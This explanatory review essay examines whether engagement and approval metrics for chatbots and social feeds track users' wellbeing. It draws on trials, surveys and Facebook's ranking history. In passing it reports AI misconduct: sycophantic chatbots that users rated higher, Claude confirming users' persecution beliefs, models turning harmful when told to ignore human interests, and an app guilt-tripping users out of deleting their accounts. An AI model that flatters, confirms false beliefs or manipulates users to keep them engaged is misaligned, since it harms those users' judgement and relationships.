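After each conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic version felt more understood than those who had talked to the neutral one. They also found the conversation more helpful, felt better and were more inclined to act on the advice. A company that asked users to rate each session would conclude that the sycophantic version was better.

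In the weekly surveys, however, satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. People in the sycophantic group were also almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family, and the gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

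This pattern resembles a much milder form of version A of the invented assistant, in that people felt good during use but did worse on relationships. They felt worse about their social lives, even though the two groups spent about the same amount of time with others. A company that measured relationships only by social time would have missed this.

Ibrahim and colleagues think people judged their friends and family against the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by a gap of 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13. The gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction, though the researchers could not randomly assign it.

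They also tested whether a sycophantic chatbot lowers people's opinion of whoever they have been arguing with. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In another, with 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough.

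Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one had no significant effect in the three-week trial on intellectual humility, how well people felt others understood them, or mood over the whole period. Before the trial began, the researchers had listed satisfaction with social interactions as an exploratory outcome rather than one of the four main ones, so that result needs confirmation from another trial. People without a chatbot did not take the weekly surveys, so the result shows that the sycophantic version did worse than the neutral one, but not whether it did better or worse than no chatbot.

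In a final experiment, 500 participants had a short conversation with each of the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, without labels and in random order, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic version got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easier to talk to than the challenging version. They were no more likely than the rest to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

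OpenAI and other companies use side-by-side preferences like these to choose between versions. Here, that would mean choosing the version that left people less satisfied with their social lives. But the people who gave these preferences were not in the three-week trial, and they had exchanged only a few messages with each version. Some of them might have chosen differently after three weeks, though people in the trial felt more understood by the sycophantic version as time went on.

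### Minutes of use and loneliness

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people use an assistant more, which neither of the previous experiments shows. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reports their four-week trial, which the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned them to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

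The engaging voice increased use to an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that at the same level of daily use, people who used either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. A later revision reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions.

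The revision is safer to rely on than the first analysis, which compared people who had spent equal time with text and with voice, even though the voice itself affected how long they stayed. Five minutes a day was below average for people using the engaging voice but above average for people using text, so comparing them mixes the effect of the voice with differences between the people.

In the trial, a design change raised engagement by about 40% without a detectable change in loneliness, social contact, dependence or problematic use. This counts against the claim that any increase in engagement lowers wellbeing. But the increase was less than two minutes a day, so a product that adds an hour a day could have a different effect.

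Differences within each group were clearer. People who chose to use the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and more prone to compulsive use, and they socialised less. The analysis controlled for people's scores at the start, so the results don't simply reflect lonely people using the chatbot more. Longer use could still be either a cause or an effect of these outcomes. For example, someone who loses a friend in the second week may become lonelier and turn to the chatbot as a result.

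Across all the groups, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the month. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or holidays may have caused both changes.

Studies that follow people for longer have found a similar association. 404 Media reported on a study that surveyed more than 2,000 people four times over a year and linked higher chatbot use to greater loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of the companion app Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. It measured how intensively participants used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

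In a study by Zhang and colleagues, people who used chatbots intensively at the first survey were more likely to be using them a year later. They also tended to use them more for companionship and to confide in them more. A company would count these people among its best-retained users. Yet heavier use at the second survey was associated with slightly lower wellbeing, even after adjusting for wellbeing at the first.

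The analysis suggests that contact with other people accounts for much of the association. Each standard deviation of extra intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less time spent with people in person. Each standard deviation of time in person went with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the part of the association that runs through social contact:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

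That is a very small number. Once the researchers controlled for later use, early use had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later. They also measured time with others only at the second survey, at the same time as wellbeing and current use, so people who had become unhappy might have withdrawn from their friends first and turned to chatbots afterwards.

The panel also lost 63% of its members. Most of them had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them, and could not be contacted. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each standard deviation of more intensive use at the start, and about 27% lower for each standard deviation of higher wellbeing. The second survey therefore under-represents both heavy users and people who were doing well, and the missing heavy users might have fared better or worse than those who stayed.

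Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by estimating each person's chance of returning and including it in their models. One useful predictor was how many earlier tasks a person had completed on Prolific, which presumably has little to do with wellbeing. The correction can't recover what happened to the people who left if they did so for reasons the researchers did not observe.

### Relief that doesn't last

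Some results favour chatbots. In Harvard's podcast discussion *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, the business professor Julian De Freitas described experiments with a chatbot designed to be caring and friendly. People felt less lonely after talking to it than before, this happened throughout a week of use, and the loneliest people benefited most. But participants were no less lonely at the start of the next day than at the start of the first.

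Suppose someone's loneliness is 60 out of 100 each morning and falls to 50 after a conversation. A survey after each conversation would show a 10-point improvement every day, while a survey each morning would show no change. Both would be accurate, but a company that used only the first could wrongly conclude that it was steadily reducing loneliness.

De Freitas thinks the temporary relief is worth celebrating, partly because other technologies have not been shown to provide it. He would like apps to combine it with encouragement to meet people and practise talking to them. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain on the same podcast, objected that relief which wears off overnight gives people a reason to come back the next day, as an addictive product does. The experiments don't settle this disagreement. Painkillers also wear off, and taking one every day may be sensible or harmful depending on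 whether it delays a better treatment.

Lonely people may benefit more from contact with other people than from a chatbot. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes an experiment in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, but the university did not report that it made anyone lonelier.

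A larger experiment from the economics network CESifo, which followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks, had less favourable results. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that chatting with a bot might improve how people felt about the conversation but could leave them lonelier. As in the trial of sycophantic AI, the measure closest to the conversation looked better than the measure of people's social lives.

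These experiments use different comparisons. De Freitas compared people's feelings before and after a conversation, while the Canadian researchers compared a chatbot with a journal and with a person. A chatbot can be better than sitting alone for an evening and still be worse than messaging a classmate. Its effect on wellbeing therefore depends on what the person would otherwise have done, as in the model where a user gives up the value of an alternative activity during a session.

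### How users rate conversations that may harm them

Experiments with a few hundred people rarely capture severe harm, because it is uncommon. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They used automated classifiers to check for three risks: that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user would hand over moral judgements to the assistant, and that the user would hand over decisions or actions that ought to reflect their own values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

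Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages with advice on when to send them, and users appeared to send them unchanged.

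Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that rewarded approval would therefore reward these conversations slightly more than others.

Ratings were different when a conversation contained signs that harm had already happened. Approval was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, and some of these users had sent a message Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. But approval was above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Thumbs ratings can therefore reflect harm that users recognise, but harm they don't recognise gets counted as success.

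The first half of that finding is partly a result of the method, because the classifiers often identified such actions from expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs-down. The second half is more informative, because someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to complain about the assistant that confirmed it.

The study has other limits. It measures a risk to people's judgement, which is only one part of wellbeing, and the researchers could not follow users after a conversation ended. Its classifiers make mistakes. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People may also rate conversations about their personal lives higher for reasons unrelated to the risk, although Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics.

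The share of rated conversations with these risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. Assistants may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Fewer people may also have given ratings to complain about simple mistakes as models made fewer of them, which would have made personal conversations a larger part of the sample. In that case, a company's feedback would shift towards riskier conversations even if they were no more common than before.

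People who feel unable to stop are also hard to recognise from logs. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes an analysis of 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to a chatbot or feared they were. The researchers compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, such as relapse and conflict with the rest of life. They found three main patterns: role-play and fantasy, emotional attachment, and endless question-and-answer sessions. People described anxiety when they tried to quit and damage to their work, studies or relationships.

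One user repeatedly deleted the app and downloaded it again. In a company's figures, each download would look like a voluntary return. Design can also make leaving harder. When users tried to delete their accounts, Character.AI warned them that they would lose "the love we shared" and their memories together.

The posts show that heavy chatbot use and distress can occur together, but not how often, because everyone in the sample had already described their use as a possible addiction. People who use chatbots heavily and happily had no reason to post. Chatbot addiction is not yet a clinical diagnosis.

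### Size, duration and who is affected

The table lists each study's measure of engagement or approval next to its wellbeing results. Some studies appear twice because they contain two kinds of evidence.

| Study | Engagement or approval | Wellbeing signals that changed | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI | Use fell by design | Less loneliness, more contact in person | Mood, broader wellbeing |
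| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week trial | Use fixed; sycophantic version rated more helpful | Lower satisfaction with human contact | Mood, time with others |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice test | 54.6% chose the sycophantic version | Not measured | Not measured |
| Fang and colleagues, assigned voice or text | Engaging voice raised use by about 40% | None in the revised analysis | Loneliness, social contact, dependence |
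| Fang and colleagues, heavier users | More minutes a day | More loneliness and dependence, less social contact | |
| Zhang and colleagues, one-year panel | More intensive and lasting use | Slightly lower wellbeing, less contact in person | Direct link from early use to later wellbeing |
| Harvard, caring chatbot | Daily conversations for a week | Less loneliness just afterwards | Loneliness the next day |
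| UBC, students | Two weeks of daily chats | None | Loneliness, compared with a journal |
| Sharma and colleagues, rated conversations | More thumbs-up ratings than average | Greater risk of distorted beliefs and judgement | |

User approval diverges from wellbeing more clearly than time spent using AI does. People sometimes liked conversations even when slower measures of their social lives or judgement looked worse. The evidence on time spent comes mainly from comparing people who chose to use AI more with people who chose to use it less. The one randomized change that increased time spent had no detectable effect on wellbeing.

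In both the trial of giving up AI and the trial of sycophantic AI, measures of people's social lives also changed while overall mood did not. If that pattern holds, a company that replaced engagement with a mood score would miss much of the effect, and one that used a broad wellbeing score might too, at least in tests lasting a few weeks.

In the two trials that randomly changed people's access to AI or its behaviour for weeks, the main differences were small, between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness at the start predicted loneliness a month later far better than anything about the chatbot did. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small changes matter when hundreds of millions of people use a product. That is true if the changes last and add up, which a three-week trial cannot establish.

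A loss on one dimension also doesn't show that a product is bad for people overall. Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness and social contact, but not everything people might have lost by giving up AI, such as help with a difficult form or a faster answer to a medical question. They don't recommend that people stop using it. The four positions disagree about whether such help can offset a small increase in loneliness, and the trial measured only the loneliness side of that comparison.

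Most of these experiments lasted between one and four weeks. Some effects appeared within that time, but the gains in competence and autonomy appeared only two weeks after people had resumed using AI. The relief from a caring chatbot was gone by the next morning. A company that measured only at the end of a session would record the relief but miss the later changes. The studies that lasted a year did not randomly assign participants, so the long-term effects remain the least certain.

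The evidence on who is most affected is mixed. The loneliest people got the most immediate relief from De Freitas's chatbot. But Fang and colleagues found more dependence among people who trusted the chatbot more or had used companion apps before, and some of the Reddit users attributed their compulsive use to loneliness. The same person could benefit from each conversation and still be harmed by habitual use.

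People who are not isolated can also be harmed. In the three-week trial, the strength of someone's social network, their agreeableness and their earlier trust in AI advice made no detectable difference to the main outcomes. In the trial of giving up AI, long-standing users benefited most, and most of them had used it for work and information rather than company. A company would miss these smaller effects if it monitored only users who seemed vulnerable, and would miss the rare conversations in which someone loses touch with reality if it monitored only averages.

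## Whether wellbeing can be measured well enough to steer by

The trials above detected effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations by recruiting hundreds of people to answer repeated questionnaires. A company that wants to steer by wellbeing needs similar information all year round, usually about smaller changes and from users who may not want to answer questions. Each of the four positions (a single score, a weighted sum, a floor and a profile) can be no better than the measurements that go into it.

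### Few answers, and from unusual people

Platforms show survey questions to a small random sample of users. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a summary of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) see some advantage in random sampling. A few very active people produce most clicks and button presses, whereas a random survey can reach anyone. But users choose whether to reply, so those who do may not be representative.

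*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok corrects for users who don't answer its surveys. The app asks some users whether they liked a video they have just seen, and others whether a video is suitable for the platform. A model estimates each person's chance of replying. TikTok then weights each answer by one divided by that chance, so that answers from people who are less likely to reply count for more.

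Suppose TikTok asks 5,000 keen users and 5,000 reluctant ones about a video. A tenth of the keen users reply, and 20 of those 500 dislike the video. Only a hundredth of the reluctant users reply, and 10 of those 50 dislike it. The raw share of dislikes is 30 out of 550, or 5.5%. Counting each keen reply as 10 people and each reluctant reply as 100 gives a weighted share of 1,200 out of 10,000, or 12%.

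The weighted figure is right only if the reluctant users who replied resemble those who didn't. If disliking a video makes a reluctant user twice as likely to reply, only about 11% of the reluctant group dislike it, not 20%, and the true overall share is 7.6%. Weighting by past reply rates can't reveal this error, because the error depends on the opinions of users who didn't reply.

TikTok also trains a model on the answers to predict what everyone else would have said. Before weighting, the model predicted 74% fewer complaints about sexual content than people made among the quarter of users least likely to reply. Weighting reduced that shortfall to 46%. Errors were smaller in most other comparisons, and weighting usually reduced them too. Yu and colleagues could check the predictions only against people who did answer, so the error for those who never answer is unknown.

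Predictions for individual items are also weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predicted answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real ones, which means they account for about 4% of the variation in answers (0.2 squared). If a platform picks posts whose predicted score is two standard deviations above average, their real scores will average only 0.4 standard deviations above. That is still useful across billions of posts, provided the errors are random. But several platforms found that the same model did better on some subjects or users than on others, and averaging does not remove a consistent error, such as one that favours cat videos over politics.

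Even so, TikTok's weighted model did what it was built to do. In live tests, it lowered the share of survey answers in which users called a video inappropriate by 3.5%. The ranking formula affects complaints about individual videos much more directly than it affects life satisfaction.

### How many people a test needs

To compare two versions, a company needs enough answers to tell a real difference from chance. For an 80% probability of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people in each group is

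n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% probability. With d = 0.05, the answer is about 6,300. The last column shows how many people the company would have to ask if 2% replied, which is an invented rate but not an optimistic one.

| Difference (standard deviations) | Answers per group | Requests per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 78,000 |
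| 0.05 | 6,300 | 314,000 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 7.8 million |

The third row matters most, because Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically shift broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare those who had its new "meaningful social interaction" ranking with a group it had kept on the old one for six months. It found no difference in general wellbeing, even though the new ranking was a bigger change than most changes to a feed.

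The company needs a larger sample if it keeps several dimensions separate. Six dimensions create six chances of a false alarm, so each needs a stricter threshold, which raises the required sample from 6,300 to about 9,700. Asking people the same question before the test reduces the sample needed. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first one roughly halves it, although everyone in the sample has to reply twice.

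A company can survey even fewer people if it asks a narrower question of the right users. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, while general wellbeing did not measurably change. One platform at the workshop said "a narrow scope works". Averages can also hide a large effect on a few users. If a change lowers wellbeing by 0.5 standard deviations for a tenth of users and does not affect the rest, the average falls by only 0.05 standard deviations. A company that knows which tenth to survey needs 63 of them in each group to detect the harm.

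### Predicting next year from the next two weeks

A product change can take months to affect wellbeing, and few companies wait that long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, reports that a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. A platform with more than 10 million monthly users runs at least 10,000 experiments a year.

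Participants agreed that short-term and long-term results usually point the same way, but their evidence concerned retention, revenue and use. They also named exceptions, including changes to content quality, which are among the changes a company would make to benefit its users. Facebook once removed some quality terms, including its clickbait penalty, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When Facebook limited notifications to the relevant ones, time spent fell at first but was higher than the comparison group's a year later.

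Economists have a method for predicting long-term outcomes from short-term results. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine two datasets. The first comes from an experiment that records only short-term results. The second is observational and follows other people long enough to record both the short-term results and the long-term outcome. The researchers use the second dataset to learn how the short-term results predict the long-term outcome, then apply that prediction to the experiment.

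Suppose a panel study finds that each standard deviation of mood today predicts 0.3 standard deviations more life satisfaction in a year, and each standard deviation of relationship quality predicts 0.5 more. In a two-week test, a new version of an assistant raises mood by 0.10 and lowers relationships by 0.04. The predicted effect on life satisfaction is

0.3 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.04 = +0.01

This is a weighted score whose weights come from data rather than group discussion, though someone still has to choose life satisfaction as the outcome.

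The prediction is right if three conditions hold. The experiment has to assign people fairly, which randomisation ensures. The link between short-term and long-term results has to be the same in both sets of data. And the version someone used has to affect their life satisfaction only through the short-term results, so that once mood and relationships are known, the version doesn't help predict life satisfaction. Athey and colleagues call this last condition surrogacy. It fails if the assistant also weakens people's independent judgement and the test doesn't measure that. Nobody can check it with these two sets of data, because neither records both the version people used and their long-term life satisfaction.

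Surrogacy can also fail when something else drives both the early signal and the later outcome, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. People with secure jobs may be cheerful today and satisfied next year, whether or not the cheerfulness does anything for them. If mood itself adds only 0.1 and the other 0.2 comes from secure jobs, an assistant that lifts mood by flattery adds 0.01 to life satisfaction and takes away 0.02. The new version then lowers life satisfaction, although the index predicted a rise. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

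Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job training programme in California and found that estimates from a year and a half of data came close to the effects measured over nine years. However, both the short-term data and the long-term outcome included employment. A company would find it harder to predict life satisfaction from two weeks of mood data, because the period is much shorter and mood is a different measure from life satisfaction.

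Even a short-term version of the same measure can miss improvements that show up later. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with results at 63 days. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but the predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the later data showed to be worth launching. Agreement can be high despite these misses when most changes have no effect. For example, if 100 of 1,000 changes are worth launching, and the predictions correctly identify 70 of them but wrongly include 20 others, they are right in 950 cases and still miss 30 of the 100 improvements.

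Two further problems apply to assistants. A permanent change keeps affecting people after the test ends, so two weeks of results cannot show its whole effect. Teams also learn to change the short-term number directly. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where use on day 7 had predicted use on day 60. A team that then sends everyone a notification every seven days raises day-7 use without raising day-60 use.

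Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are enough to check whether a surrogate works. For wellbeing, a company could keep a random group of users on an old version for a year, then survey them and a comparison group on the new version. If 63% of participants dropped out, as in the panel of Character.AI users, the company would need about 17,000 people per group to finish with 6,300. It might also replace the new version several times during the year, so the result would describe a series of versions instead of one.

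### Whether a 7 means the same for everyone

Survey answers depend on how people use the scale as well as on how well their lives are going. Two people with equally good lives may answer 6 and 8 because one of them avoids high numbers. Stray and colleagues note that demographic groups tend to answer questions differently, and that people adjust their answers towards what others would approve of. Platforms at the 2024 workshop found it hard to get anything other than a 4 or 5 on five-point scales, which leaves little room to record an improvement. YouTube once spread out the answers at the top by wording most of the options as superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

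A larger sample doesn't solve this. The Global Flourishing Study surveys about 200,000 people in 22 countries, an average of about 9,000 per country. By the formula above, that is enough to detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two typical countries. But it can't show whether people in one country live better or rate themselves more generously, because both would produce the same difference in scores.

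One correction is to have everyone rate the same short descriptions of lives. Suppose Ana rates a hard life 2 and a good one 8, while Ben rates them 4 and 9. Both rate their own lives 6. Ana has placed herself two-thirds of the way from the hard life to the good one, and Ben two-fifths, so Ana is doing better by this measure. The method assumes that Ana and Ben picture the same lives from the descriptions, and that they judge themselves by the standard they apply to others. It also makes the survey longer, which is a problem when few people answer even short ones.

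How much these differences in rating habits matter depends on the decision. In an A/B test, random assignment spreads generous and cautious raters evenly across both groups, so a difference between the averages still reflects the versions. People who use the whole scale do affect that difference more, because the same improvement changes their ratings by more points. Rating habits can distort a fixed floor more. If a company requires a relationships score of at least 40 in every country, it may block a version where people rate cautiously and release it where they rate generously, even though the version does equal harm in both places. A floor set relative to a control group in the same country avoids this.

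Randomisation also doesn't help if the product changes how people use the scale, for example by lowering their expectations. The company would then see a statistically significant gain without any real improvement. Asking users to rate the described lives again at the end of the test might reveal the shift. The problem also enters the ranking formula through predicted survey answers. In one part of TikTok's model, the three most important inputs were language, region and device, so a prediction may partly reflect how people in a region answer surveys.

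### What a benchmark score shows about users

Benchmarks judge what an assistant says, without surveys or users. They are also fast, so they appeal to companies with thousands of decisions to make. One example is HumaneBench, which Building Humane Technology, a public benefit corporation founded in 2024, created, according to the technology news site Built In. It scores models on principles that include honesty, safety, empowering users and protecting their attention, according to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*. HumaneBench tests models in 800 situations, such as a teenager worried about body image, under three conditions.

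The news site ForkLog reports that all 15 models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 67% turned harmful after a simple instruction to ignore human interests. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept behaving well. Building Humane Technology's *Can AI Be Humane?*, an invitation to discuss the results, gives the number of models as 14. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The result is useful to a business that builds a product on someone else's model because it shows how easily an instruction can make the model behave harmfully, but it does not show what happens to the teenager.

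A benchmark score can stand in for wellbeing only if the judge recognises the behaviour, the model behaves the same way with real users, and the behaviour affects their lives in the expected direction. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had experts check a subset of the judge's verdicts for ImpactBench, but this tests only the first condition.

A text can easily appear to follow a principle without following it, so even that first step is uncertain. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) tested whether a large language model could judge texts against principles set by the UK's financial regulator. On the regulator's Consumer Duty, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 27% when the researchers stuffed the texts with the right keywords. Conversations with an assistant differ from financial documents, but the same weakness would let an assistant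 score well by talking about a user's autonomy while steering the user's decision.

The best evidence on the last step comes from experiments that change one behaviour and follow the users. In the three-week trial of sycophantic AI, the agreeable model, which would score poorly on most such benchmarks, lowered users' satisfaction with their social lives but had no significant effect on mood. This gives some reason to think a sycophancy score can predict one dimension of wellbeing over three weeks, but much less reason to think it can predict overall wellbeing.

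Testing a whole benchmark this way would be harder. A researcher could measure how ten models affect their users and compare those effects with the models' benchmark scores, but with ten points, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant. The researcher would also have to assign people to models at random, since people who choose a companion app differ from those who choose an office assistant. It would be easier to train two versions of one model that differ on a single principle, such as encouraging breaks, and assign users to one or the other.

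### Inferring mood from behaviour

Conversations with an assistant reveal far more about a person's state of mind than clicks do. A company could use them to estimate every user's mood each day, which would eliminate the problem of low response rates. *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (Docherty and Biega, 2022) mentions studies that detect eating disorders from browsing histories and signs of depression from social media posts. It also cites a warning that behavioural data never simply reflects what a person is like, because the device and the situation shape it too.

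Errors matter more for individuals than for averages. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of depressed users and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Among a million users, of whom 5% are depressed, it flags 40,000 correctly and 95,000 wrongly, so about 70% of the people on the list are not depressed. A company that knows these error rates can still recover the true share:

(13.5% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 5%

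The company could therefore compare the averages for two versions even though the classifier is unreliable for any one person. This stops working if one version changes how people write. If it makes unhappy users sound cheerful, the classifier misses more of them, and the average improves even if users are no happier.

The company now holds a list of 135,000 people marked as depressed, most of them wrongly. The list threatens their privacy because the company could leak it, sell it or use it to time advertisements. Stray and colleagues note that respecting privacy may mean not trying to work out whether someone has an illness, even though early help might benefit them. They ask whether a platform that can infer that someone has an eating disorder should hide the dieting videos that person has asked to see.

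A company seldom needs to infer every user's mood to choose between versions. It can collect the 6,300 answers per group from people who agreed to give them, and it can delete the names. Inferring everyone's mood makes sense mainly if the company intends to treat individuals differently, and in that case the 70% error rate applies in full.

### Causes outside the product

Docherty and Biega have a more basic objection to measuring wellbeing one user at a time. They distinguish accounts of wellbeing as feeling good or functioning well from structural accounts, which tie it to people's circumstances, such as income, housing, pollution and access to health care, and to how these differ by class, race and gender. Digital wellbeing is usually measured by whether people control their own use. In their view, this makes wellbeing a matter of personal responsibility and lets platforms avoid accountability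 while people keep using them. The phrase "time well spent", which Mark Zuckerberg adopted, fits this pattern because it makes users responsible for managing their time better.

A night-shift worker might talk to a chatbot at four in the morning because nobody else is awake. A survey would record loneliness and heavy use, and an app might respond with a reminder to take a break, but neither would record the shift pattern. A company that saw only the scores could conclude that this person uses the product badly.

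This criticism applies less to an A/B test, because both groups contain night-shift workers and comparing the groups cancels out their circumstances. The test can show which version leaves these workers less lonely, but it misses any effect that reaches both groups. If a feed changes what newspapers publish, or an assistant leads employers to cut the jobs where people made friends, users of both versions are affected and the test shows no difference. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about publishers, and warn against reading null results as proof that platforms have no effect on wellbeing.

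The structural account is harder to turn into a number than the measures Docherty and Biega criticise, and they accept that it makes universally comparable measures difficult to create. A company cannot wait for housing policy to change before it chooses a version, but it can report results separately for people in different circumstances. That would show whether a version helps users who have friends nearby and harms those who don't. However, each comparison needs its own 6,300 people per group to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations.

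## Whether adding signals fixes the problem or moves it

Platforms have changed their ranking formulas without good measures of wellbeing. Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, interviewed the researcher Jonathan Stray, who thought nobody had ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. Much of what outsiders know about the results comes from leaked documents, most of them from Facebook.

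### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, the head of Facebook's News Feed announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that the feed would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to improve wellbeing, and that he expected time spent to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, found a second motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

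The new measure, known as MSI, gave points for each interaction a post received. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports these weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Substantial comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A substantial comment from a stranger therefore earned 9 points, nine times the value of a like before this adjustment.

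Facebook based the weights for different interactions partly on a survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. An interaction could therefore get a high weight because it made people post more, so the weights still partly reflected engagement. Many people in the survey placed little value on having their posts reshared, but a reshare without added text still counted five times as much as a like.

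The measure was also an indirect one, using comments as a proxy for meaningful contact and meaningful contact as a proxy for wellbeing. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a blog post that gives only its author's views, points out that Facebook inferred the link between meaningful contact and wellbeing from earlier research on active and passive use of social media. It adds that Facebook published no evaluation of whether the change worked. An internal survey of 100,000 people later found no difference in general wellbeing.

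The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on Facebook declined, while Metz cites an internal note saying that time spent looking at the News Feed rose. Both could be true if people watched less video elsewhere on the site. One memo said posts from close connections were more trustworthy and users found them more meaningful. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt their feeds had got worse.

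The people who write posts had adapted to the formula. A Polish political party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. The chief executive of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, told Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Both had something to gain from these accounts, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own choices. But Facebook's own analysis gives them some support, because it found that posts linking to BuzzFeed and other popular publishers got more clicks when the comments were more negative.

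### Repairs to the formula

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that Facebook counted each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it cut the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that Merrill and Oremus's headline singles out anger, when Facebook had given the extra weight to all the new reactions. The correction is fair, but giving them all the same weight was a mistake because they had very different meanings. By 2019 the company's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic political posts.

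In 2020 people clicked the angry reaction 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied only about 3% as many points as likes. They could still affect the ranking because they were concentrated on certain posts. A company that checked only each signal's share of the total would miss this.

After Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. But Facebook changed other weights in the same round of revisions, so the improvement may not be due to the angry reaction alone.

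One of those other changes closed a loophole that had let a single-character comment count as much as 15 likes. Demotions were also flawed. Facebook's software could halve the score of a post it classified as bad. The average score was a few hundred, but scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion, so those posts stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.
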